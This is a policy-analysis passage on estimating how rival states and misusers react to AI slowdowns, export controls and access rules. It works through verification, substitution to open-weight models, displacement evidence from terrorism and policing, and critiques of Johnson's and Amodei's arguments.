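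### How China responded to chip export controls

Export controls give a longer record of Chinese reactions to American policy than any pause does. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since December 2024 US rules have banned selling China the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours, which favours slowing AI down, puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's.

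Chinese companies found several ways around the controls. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits. Smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, some with false labels. The largest workaround was renting chips in other countries, which the rules long allowed. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them and carry it home.

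China's own chips have filled less of the gap. Only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. They would then triple the computing power China could otherwise use, equivalent to about five months of progress by the rule of thumb above.

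Enforcement changed these reactions. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. On 19 November 2026 a US rule began to require licences for large amounts of advanced American computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and DeepSeek has begun moving to Huawei's chips. An estimate made a month after such a rule would miss most of this, because companies can rent computing power elsewhere within weeks but need years to build a chip industry.

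Beijing has sometimes overruled what companies wanted. In January 2026, the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. A state that cared only about winning the AI race would have let them buy it. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) likewise describes an incentive for Chinese policymakers to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. A rival with that aim may accept slower progress for years.

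China's government has also slowed its own developers for domestic reasons. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Most of the testing since then has been for political content. Sheehan thinks Beijing now has the machinery to deal with a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. That threat could lead to similar delays.

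This record is in one respect a poor guide to how China would respond to a halt. Export controls take something away from China. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses complaints about distillation to contain it. A halt restrains only the country that orders it, so a rival has no need to retaliate. A package that combined a halt with tighter export controls could provoke both the reaction to the halt and the reaction to the controls, so the analyst should estimate the response to the whole package.

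### The renunciation of biological weapons

Great powers have rarely given up a whole class of weapons on their own. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons but includes no inspections.

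Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug organisation. The Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

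The case shows that restraint by one side, even with a signed treaty, doesn't guarantee restraint by the other, but it doesn't show that American restraint made the Soviet programme grow. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and genetic engineering gave its scientists a new reason to ask for money in the early 1970s. The Soviets might well have built as much or more if the Americans had continued their own programme.

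Soviet officials also didn't believe the announcement. Ken Alibek, who was deputy head of Biopreparat before he emigrated, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans were only hiding their programme better. So the case can't show how a rival responds to restraint it believes in.

The stakes were also lower. The United States kept its nuclear weapons and thought that it lost little by giving up germ weapons, so a rival had little to gain by ignoring the renunciation. An AI leader that halts gives up much more, and a rival could gain much more. The secrecy is a stronger parallel, because for about two decades the United States had no right to inspect the laboratories where the danger was growing.

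### Verification

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. During those same years the Soviet government was hiding Biopreparat, a biological weapons program that violated a 1972 treaty with no provision for inspections. A change of leadership can't explain why it kept one agreement and broke the other. Inspection is a more likely reason, although missiles are also much easier to count than flasks of pathogens.

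Verification changes what an analyst has to estimate. Suppose both states agree to hold back, and a rival that cheated would gain G if nobody noticed. If inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *d*, it gains nothing and loses a benefit worth P, such as access to chips. It then cheats only if

(1 − d)G > dP.

In the halt example, the analyst thought the rival's gain from speeding up under the halt was equally likely to be anywhere from −$4 billion to $4 billion. Suppose the benefit it would lose is worth $8 billion:

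| Chance of catching a cheat | Rival cheats if its gain is above | Chance that it cheats | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | $0.9 billion | 39% | 3.3 points |
| 20% | $2 billion | 25% | 5 points |
| 33% | $4 billion | 0% | 8 points |

Inspections can be worthwhile even if they miss most cheating. The chance of catching a cheat is easier to estimate than a foreign government's intentions, because inspectors can run exercises in which one team hides a training run in a data centre and another tries to find it. The analyst still has to guess what the rival would gain by cheating and what it would hate to lose, but her estimate of whether it will cheat no longer depends on those guesses alone.

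A rival will keep an agreement only if it would lose something by breaking it, and the leader may have to provide that benefit. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because the leader stops sharing if the laggard cheats. When the prize for being first is large, however, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the states is moderate.

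Large training runs are more like missiles than germs, because they need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. But the engineers in Malaysia show that a run can happen in a third country, so inspectors would need access to data centres outside both states. They would also struggle to detect a new training method that lets a small cluster do the work of a large one.

Inspectors' reports can change how states behave. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability. An accurate report could therefore ease a race, but it could also show two states that they are nearly level, which might tempt both to cut corners on safety.

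Tan expects verification to slow a race during development but to become unstable at "breakout", when one state is close to success. The inequality above shows why. If the gain from cheating jumps from $4 billion to $100 billion while the penalty stays at $8 billion, inspectors have to catch about 93% of cheats instead of 33%. Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the earlier example of his model, with V at 40, neither state gains by deploying first if the second is guaranteed about 34% of the value. The two states would have to agree on that share, and on how to enforce it, before either knew who would win.

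## Estimating how misusers adapt

A government can negotiate agreements and inspections with a rival state, but not with thieves, fraudsters and would-be attackers. Their behavior is easier to estimate in one respect, because an analyst can look for an average across many people, whereas an estimate for a rival state may depend on what a few leaders believe.

A misuser stopped by a safeguard may give up, wait for a better chance, or switch to another tool or target. Economists call such switching *substitution*, which is a form of displacement.

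Suppose misusers make 10 equally harmful attempts with an AI model, and a new access rule stops 8 of them. In a fixed-hazard estimate, the rule removes 8 attempts' worth of harm. But suppose half of the blocked misusers switch to a substitute that is 60% as useful, so that each of their attempts does 60% as much harm. Those 4 attempts do 2.4 attempts' worth of harm. The 2 attempts the rule didn't stop bring the total to 4.4, so the rule removes 5.6 attempts' worth of harm.

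If *m* is the share of blocked misusers who switch and *u* is the usefulness of the substitute, the rule removes

8 × (1 − mu).

Ignoring substitution means assuming that *m* is zero. Research on terrorism and crime gives some idea of how often people switch, and tests of AI models give some idea of how good the substitutes are.

### Hijackings after metal detectors

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found in a 1978 study that there were far fewer hijackings afterwards, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what happened to other kinds of attack.

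They used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, so it can detect when one type falls as another rises. They added a test of whether the numbers shifted when each of six policies began. After the detectors arrived, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages in a building rose.

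Enders explained that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do, so when one type of attack starts to require more resources, they switch to similar types. That fits the results fairly well, since a kidnapping gives a group hostages to bargain with, as a hijacking does.

These results show that attackers substituted, but they don't give a value for *mu*, because they count a kidnapping and a hijacked airliner as one attack each. The harm per attack can also rise. The US National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but the human toll was greater. This corresponds to a *u* above 100% in the formula.

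Timing is another difficulty. The United States and Cuba agreed to return or punish hijackers in the same year the detectors were introduced, and quarterly data can't easily separate the effects of two policies that began so close together. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counterterrorism measures, found almost no high-quality evaluations. It accepted that detectors reduce hijackings but said only that there "may" be a substitution effect.

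Some official ratings don't account for substitution. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. That may be right, but a government deciding whether screening makes people safer also needs to count any kidnappings that replaced hijackings.

### Crime that moves and safety that spreads

Police face the same problem when they send extra patrols to a *hot spot*, a small area with a lot of crime. Burglars may move to nearby streets, but crime there may also fall, an effect criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*.

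Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the *weighted displacement quotient* to measure both. It compares the treated area, a buffer zone around it and a comparison area that the patrols don't affect. For example, with invented burglary figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated area | 100 | 60 |
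| Buffer zone | 200 | 190 |
| Comparison area | 1,000 | 900 |

The analyst divides the first two areas' figures by the comparison area's figure for the same period, then divides the change in the buffer by the change in the treated area:

(190/900 − 200/1,000) ÷ (60/900 − 100/1,000) = −0.33.

Burglary fell by 10% in the comparison area, so without the patrols the treated area would have had about 90 burglaries and the buffer 180. The patrols prevented 30 burglaries in the treated area and pushed 10 into the buffer, even though the buffer's total fell. A quotient of −0.33 means a third of the burglaries prevented in the treated area moved to the buffer, which is a leakage rate of 33%. A positive quotient means the benefit spread to the buffer, and anything below −1 means the patrols did more harm in the buffer than good in the treated area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas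 for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives a formula for the *total net effect*, which here is 20 burglaries prevented.

The quotient isn't useful if crime didn't fall in the treated area, and it can swing widely when the numbers are small. Wheeler (2018) found in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* that the quotient can't be given a confidence interval, and proposed a related statistic that can.

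Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, pooled evaluations using a different measure, the ratio of the change in the comparison area to the change in the treated or surrounding area. Of the 44 evaluations they found, 16 had enough data to pool. Several of these reported more than one result, so the review calculated a best case and a worst case. Relative to the comparison areas, crime was 13–28% lower in the treated areas and 4–12% lower in the surrounding areas, though the 4% could be due to chance. In the five randomised trials, the benefits clearly spread to the surrounding areas.

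A larger review, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), reached the same conclusion. It covered 65 studies with 78 tests, and 62 of the tests reported noteworthy reductions in crime. Where the studies measured effects in nearby areas, the benefits were more likely to spread there than crime was to move there.

One explanation is that offenders don't know where the extra patrols end, so they overestimate the risk nearby. Another is that the police arrested some people who had been committing crimes in both places. Bowers and colleagues doubt that arrests are the whole explanation, because benefits also spread from schemes that relied on better locks or lighting.

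Some of the results behind the average are bad. In Bogotá, researchers randomly chose 756 of 1,919 high-crime street segments for extra policing or city services. Property crime rose on nearby streets by more than it fell on the intensively policed ones.

Displacement is also hard to detect when a buffer zone has much more crime than the treated area. In Bowers and colleagues' worst case, the margin of error allows for a 5% rise in the surrounding areas. If those areas started with two and a half times as much crime as the treated areas, a 5% rise would cancel the 13% reduction. The reviews also would not detect burglars switching to online fraud. They are therefore good evidence that crime doesn't always move, but weaker evidence about how much moves when it does.

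An AI regulator has to judge whether blocked misusers are more likely to give up, like the burglars, or switch methods, like the hijackers. Someone who makes a harmful request out of curiosity may well give up after a refusal, and might assume that other services are watching too. An organised group that has already chosen a victim has more reason to look for another tool. Switching models is also easier than moving to an unfamiliar street, since a substitute may be available to download.

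### How good the substitutes are

An open-weight model is the most obvious substitute, because once people have copies, its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or ban anyone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that such models trail restricted ones by four to seven months in carrying out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

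The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best restricted models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a restricted model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so neither test shows how a model would do against a well-protected company.

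Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed restricted ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. According to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that bias affects Epoch AI's index, the true lag could be closer to eight months. The lag may also change as American developers restrict distillation.

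The same lag in months can matter more for some kinds of misuse than for others, so an analyst should estimate *u* separately for each kind rather than derive it from the lag alone. A misuser who needs help with a short task may find an older model just as good, while one who wants a model to carry out a long attack alone may find that it fails partway through. The analyst also shouldn't assume that the lag will hold after a sudden advance. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in ability in April 2026, from two restricted models, and says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

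A less capable substitute can still be more dangerous, because nobody monitors a model that a misuser runs on his own computer. The developer of a restricted model may notice him after a few attempts and ban him. Refusals also offer little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks.

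Open-weight models can also be cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two restricted models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. A misuser who can afford many more attempts may make up some of the difference in ability.

It is much harder to find out how many misusers switch to another model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse, and a company can sometimes recognise a banned user who comes back. But it can't track anyone who moves to a competitor or a downloaded model, so it can't tell whether a banned user who never returns has given up or is working elsewhere. The reports can therefore show that some misusers persist, but not what share of them do.

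### When attackers and defenders both invest in AI

The formula for the access rule treats *m* and *u* as fixed, but misusers may also put more effort into attacking when defences improve. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who each decide how much to invest in AI. With a single system to defend, the chance of a break-in is

q₀h ÷ (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δd)).

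Here q₀ is the chance of a break-in when neither side uses AI, and *d* is the defender's investment. The attacker's investment raises *h*, the strength of attacks, from its starting value of 1, and lowers δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defence. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the *adversarial discount*.

Suppose q₀ is 20%, the defender invests 3 units and δ starts at 1. If the attacker also invests, *h* doubles and δ halves:

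| | No AI defence | AI defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker doesn't use AI | 20% | 6% |
| Attacker uses AI | 33% | 17% |

Under a fixed-hazard estimate, which uses the top row, the defence cuts the risk by 14 percentage points. If the attacker adopts AI only because of the defence, the risk falls from 20% to 17%, a cut of 3 points. If he would have used AI anyway, it falls from 33% to 17%, a cut of 16 points, which is slightly more than the fixed-hazard estimate.

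Bono thinks attackers now use AI whatever the defender does, because starting takes almost no resources. How much they invest still depends on the defence. In a middle range of the model, they invest more as defences grow, because there is more defence to wear down, and then less as attacking stops being worthwhile.

A defender with many systems has to spread its attention. Bono measures how much an extra unit of investment helps the attacker at the start of the contest, relative to how much it helps the defender, so a ratio below 1 favours the defender. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for one system, and a fixed capacity to analyse warnings has to cover ten. If the defender examines each system separately, the ratio rises to 5. If warnings from one system are fully useful for protecting the others, it stays at 0.5, and if they are half as useful, it is about 0.9. Even with full sharing, having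 more systems gives attackers more chances to break in.

Shared warnings can also change which attacks people choose. An attack that touches several systems leaves traces in each, so if a defender connects those traces, attackers may prefer a simpler, weaker attack. Bono expects attackers with a lot to gain, such as states, to simplify their methods but keep attacking. For them, better defence lowers *u* more than *m*. The argument for a threshold at which attackers switch is weak, however, because Bono assumes that complex attacks are worthwhile when the defender connects nothing and not worthwhile when it connects enough, which already guarantees a threshold in between.

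A defence can look more effective than it is when attackers switch to other targets. Suppose a break-in would cost either of two companies 100, and an attacker has a 10% chance of success against the first and 12% against the second. He attacks the second, so the expected loss is 12. If the second company cuts its risk to 8%, he attacks the first instead, and the expected loss is 10. The second company's expected loss has fallen by 12, but the total has fallen by only 2.

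Bono argues that companies therefore spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information about attacks. This is plausible, but Bono says it hasn't been formally derived for many defenders. AI developers could face similar incentives. A strict access rule at one company may mostly send misusers to another, and counting those who moved would require records from both.

### As the substitutes improve

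Better substitutes reduce the benefit of the access rule directly, and they may also persuade more misusers to switch. The table shows how much of the original 10 attempts' worth of harm the rule removes:

| Usefulness of the substitute | Half switch | 80% switch | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 120% | 3.2 | 0.3 | −1.6 |

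The rule increases harm only when *mu* is above 1, which requires a substitute more harmful than the original. If the rule also keeps out security staff who would have prevented as much harm as one attempt causes, it breaks even when *mu* is 0.875. If half of misusers switch, the substitute has to be 175% as harmful as the original to reach that point, but if all of them switch, 87.5% is enough.

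An early estimate can overstate a rule's benefit because some misusers wait for better substitutes before switching. Suppose misusers make 10 attempts a month and the rule blocks 8 of them. Open-weight models improve steadily from 60% to 100% of the restricted model's usefulness over six months, which is within the range of lags that AISI measured. Half of those blocked switch to open-weight models at once, a quarter switch when those models are as good as the restricted one, and the rest give up. The rule then removes an average of 4.8 attempts' worth of harm a month for the first six months and 2 a month after that.

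Over the year, that comes to about 41 attempts' worth of harm, compared with 96 in a fixed-hazard estimate. Most of the benefit comes in the first half of the year. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and if software companies use those months to fix flaws that the restricted model can find, the misusers who waited will have fewer left to exploit.

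## Checking a finished estimate for errors about reactions

An analyst can now include both displacement and the rival's reaction in one estimate of the halt. Suppose a quarter of the 6 points of risk removed at the leader, or 1.5 points, reappears elsewhere, and the rival's contribution rises from 5 points to 8, as the experts expected. The halt then leaves 4 points at the leader, 1 from the delay, 1.5 from displaced work and 8 from the rival. The total is 14.5 points, against 15 without the halt, so stopping the leading developer for a year would lower the risk by only half a point.

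Other assumptions give different totals. If the rival has been relying on the leader's models and published research, its contribution might fall from 8 points to 3, and the total would be 9.5. Or the rival may get faster because it gains the staff and customers who leave the leader. The 8 points would then already include the 1.5 for their departure, and the total would be 13.

| What the analyst assumes | Displaced work | Rival | Total with the halt | Compared with no halt |
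|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 lower |
| Some work moves, and the rival speeds up | 1.5 | 8 | 14.5 | 0.5 lower |
| The work that moves is what speeds up the rival | Inside the 8 | 8 | 13 | 2 lower |
| Some work moves, and the rival has less to copy | 1.5 | 3 | 9.5 | 5.5 lower |
| All the work moves, and the rival carries on | 6 | 5 | 16 | 1 higher |

Most errors about reactions come from settling on one of these rows without considering the others.

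### "If we stop, they will do it anyway"

The easiest error to spot is in the first row, where the analyst gives the rival the same number under both policies. Sometimes the number is the same, for example if the rival has a fixed plan and budget, but the analyst should have a reason for thinking so.

The opposite error is to assume that others will do everything the leader stops doing. Anthropic came close to making this error in June 2026. Pigman (2026) reports in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* that the company said a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped.

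"They will do it anyway" can mean that rivals will continue their own work or that they will also do the leader's. If they only continue their own work, they aren't reacting to the halt, and it removes the leader's share of the danger with no drawback except the delay. If they also do the leader's work, all 6 points come back and the halt does net harm. People often offer evidence for the first meaning, such as a rival's determination to win, and then conclude that a halt would do harm, which follows from the second.

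The second meaning can be right for misuse, since a criminal can switch to another model. It fits training accidents poorly, because the leader's accidents don't happen elsewhere just because a rival is still training.

An analyst can check whether an estimate assumes a complete reaction by changing the size of the policy. Under that assumption, a six-week delay and a ten-year ban both achieve nothing. A rule requiring the leader to secure its model weights would also achieve nothing if it slowed the leader at all. If the answer stays the same at every size, the analyst has probably assumed the reaction instead of estimating it. Even in models of carbon leakage, higher emissions elsewhere offset an average of only 27% of the cut.

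Another sign of an error is that the harm described in the argument falls on the company rather than the public. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) calls the race a prisoner's dilemma because a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. That is a good reason for a company not to volunteer, but a government ordering a halt needs to know about the total danger, which can fall even if the company loses its place. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's more careful statement that a "meaningful" pause needs several leading laboratories in several countries to agree. That may well be true, but it leaves open how much a smaller pause would achieve.

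### Rivals that slow down, and rivals that react to business as usual

Analysts who allow for a reaction often assume it can only raise the rival's figure. A range that starts at the rival's present 5 points and runs upwards, say from 5 to 14, is a sign of this. The rival might also slow down. Chinese developers that follow American ones would have less to follow if the Americans did less, although ChinaTalk describes a common intuition that China would keep roughly its present speed until it took the lead. Displacement may also be smaller than people expect, since ChinaTalk doubts that all the revenue American companies lost would go to Chinese ones.

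The experts' 8 points and the 3 points for a rival with less to copy don't necessarily conflict, because the same rival may try harder and have less to work with. If losing the leader's work cuts the rival's danger to three fifths, as the fall from 5 to 3 implies, then the 8 points become 4.8 and the halt's total is 11.3. This assumes the loss slows a rushing rival as much as a careful one, which may be too optimistic, because a rival short of good ideas might take bigger risks.

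The rival also reacts when there is no halt, and its 5 points are its reaction to a leader that carries on at full speed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and American technology and defence circles took notice. It argues that the story of a race may misrepresent China's priorities, and that it has distorted debate about AI in both countries and undermined cooperation between them. The article is about rhetoric and doesn't measure how much faster anyone works because of it, but it is a reason to doubt that the rival's figure will stay at 5.

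Suppose another year of launches by the leader raises the chance that the rival speeds up from 25% to 40%. Without the halt, the rival then contributes 6.8 points to a total of 16.8. The total with the halt is 14.5, so the halt lowers the risk by 2.3 points instead of 0.5. But if the leader pulls so far ahead that the rival is discouraged, and the chance falls to 15%, the total without the halt is 13.8 and the halt raises the risk by 0.7 points. An analyst who has copied last year's figures into the "no halt" column has probably not considered how the rival would react to continued launches.

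### Counting the same work twice

Double counting is hard to see in a finished table because each row looks reasonable alone. The analyst has to write down which engineers, customers and chips each number includes. If the same engineers appear in both the displaced work and the rival's extra speed, the analyst has to remove one of the entries. The experts may not know whether their 50% includes the effect of hiring the leader's staff, or only half of them may have included it. If half of the displaced work is already counted in the 8, the total is 13.75.

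The double counting in the combined estimate makes the halt look worse because it inflates the harm that reactions cause. An analyst can also double count in the halt's favour. For example, she might credit the halt with slowing the rival because the leader publishes less, then credit it again because the rival's next model comes out late, when the late release may be a result of the same slowdown.

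### When the rival reads the estimate

Governments often publish their reasons for a policy, and rivals read them. For example, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, covered the American debate of September 2026, in which technology executives asked for a slowdown and officials refused a moratorium. The Chinese commentators it quoted saw no disagreement and thought both sides wanted to contain China. One commentator, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to slow while it kept going.

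Commentary in a state newspaper is weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes, and weaker evidence of what it will do. But if officials in Beijing did think a halt was a trick, the estimated risk would fall, though an analyst could easily assume the opposite. In the running example, the rival becomes more likely to speed up because a stalled leader is easier to overtake. A rival that doesn't believe the leader has stalled lacks that reason, so its contribution would stay near 5 points and the halt's total would be 11.5. Disbelief would raise the estimate only if the analyst had counted on the halt to reassure the rival and make it more careful.

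Publishing a break-even figure also shows a rival how to influence the decision. If a government announces that it will keep the halt only while the rival seems unlikely to speed up, a rival that wants the halt to continue knows to act reassuringly in public. Its reassuring statements are then weaker evidence than anything it said before the announcement. An analyst should therefore note the date of her evidence and prefer evidence that is hard to fake, such as what the rival does with its chips.

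### Johnson's claim that a moratorium would cost the American edge

On 15 September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He had made a similar point on CNN two days earlier, adding that national security had to be balanced against making sure the models are safe (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

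Johnson's claim doesn't depend on China reacting to the moratorium, though it sounds as if it does. China only has to continue its work while the United States pauses. Whether he is right depends mostly on how long the moratorium lasts, which he didn't specify. If China is seven months behind and keeps its present pace, a six-month moratorium leaves the United States about a month ahead. With a two-year moratorium the United States would lose its lead, and with a one-year moratorium it might, depending on how much China gains by following the United States.

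Johnson also told reporters that companies should slow down if they want to. But a voluntary slowdown would lose the United States as much ground to China as a moratorium that slowed companies equally. He could reply that companies can reverse a voluntary slowdown in a day while a law takes longer to repeal, or that he doesn't expect them to slow by much. Both replies are reasonable, but they concern the form and size of a slowdown, which his remark about China's edge doesn't cover.

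The largest gap is in the step from losing an edge to being less safe. Johnson named a countervailing risk but did not estimate its size or that of the danger a moratorium would remove. To include his concern in the running example, an analyst would need a new row. If the government regards a Chinese lead as equal in harm to 10 points, and thinks the halt makes one 20 percentage points more likely, that row adds 2 points of harm. This would turn the half-point gain in the combined estimate into a loss of 1.5, but would leave 3.5 of the 5.5 points gained when the rival has less to copy. The analyst also has to ask what harm the government has in mind, because the danger of an accident at a Chinese laboratory is already counted in the rival's row.

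So Johnson may be right about a long moratorium. But his remark is not an argument against the measures he favours, independent auditors and more transparency, because they slow developers only a little. It also doesn't apply to Amodei's request, which was for slower development, not a stop, as Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*.

### Amodei's argument for an extra year or two

TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes an essay in which Amodei argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His argument depends on the slowdown buying "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and on developers using that time to advance alignment.

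Rivals affect the first condition because it depends on how long it takes for *any* developer to reach the critical level. Suppose the leading American developer would get there in 24 months, its nearest American competitor three months later, and the first Chinese developer seven months after the leader. Suppose also that any developer that slows down takes 12 months longer, and that the others keep their pace except where the table shows a change.

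| Who slows down | First to reach the critical level | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | American competitor, month 27 | 3 months |
| All American developers | Chinese developer, month 31 | 7 months |
| All American developers, and China can't get ahead by following | American leader, month 36 | 12 months |
| Everyone | American leader, month 36 | 12 months |

In this example, one company can't cause a year's delay by slowing down alone. American developers can do so together only if China depends heavily on them. In that case, China would arrive about 13.5 months after the leader's original date, so even a two-year American slowdown would cause a delay of little more than a year. If any rival speeds up in response, all of these delays get shorter.

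According to Global Times, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes the agreements he proposes, from easiest to hardest: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, shared testing before release, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Only the speed limit would clearly buy time, so the most feasible agreement does little to satisfy the condition his argument depends on.

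In the essay, he writes that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", and he argues for tighter controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models. China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering, so an estimate of China's response has to cover the export controls as well as the slowdown.

Even with those doubts, Amodei's argument is stronger than an unqualified claim that slowing down makes people safer, because he states conditions that an analyst can check. But he gives no number for "greatly reduce", so nobody can tell how many months would be enough.

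### What the estimate should report

In the running example, the estimate that the halt lowers risk by half a point assumes a 50% chance that the rival speeds up. With displacement included, total risk under the halt is 8.5 + 12q, where q is that chance. At 40% the halt lowers risk by 1.7 points, and at 60% it raises risk by 0.7. Experts who can't defend 50% against 40% or 60% therefore can't say whether the halt helps, so giving a minister only the half-point figure would be misleading.

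A useful report starts with a value for each policy, and there should be more than two policies:

| Policy | Total risk at the experts' figures | If the rival is certain not to speed up | If it is certain to speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 15 | 12 | 24 |
| Halt by the leader alone | 14.5 | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| Halt with an agreement, if inspectors catch one cheat in three | 8.5 | 8.5 | 20.5 |

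Reading across the first two rows can mislead, because the halt is 3.5 points better in both of the last two columns. The halt is worse only if it speeds up a rival that otherwise wouldn't have sped up. So the next item to report is the break-even response. Given the rival's 25% chance of speeding up without a halt, the halt is better as long as that chance stays below about 54% with one, or equivalently as long as the rival contributes less than 8.5 points.

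The analyst should then say which evidence would matter most in deciding whether the true figure is above or below 54%. The experts' 50% is on the favourable side by too little to rely on, and the short pauses of 2026 can't settle the question. Evidence about how much the rival depends on the leader's work could. If losing that work cuts the rival's danger to three fifths, even a rival that is certain to speed up contributes only 8.4 points, and the halt is still better by a tenth of a point. The Chinese developer that missed a planned release after American companies began to block copying is a small piece of evidence for that kind of dependence. A government with money for one more study would probably learn more by finding out how well the rival works without the leader's models than by asking another panel what the rival intends.
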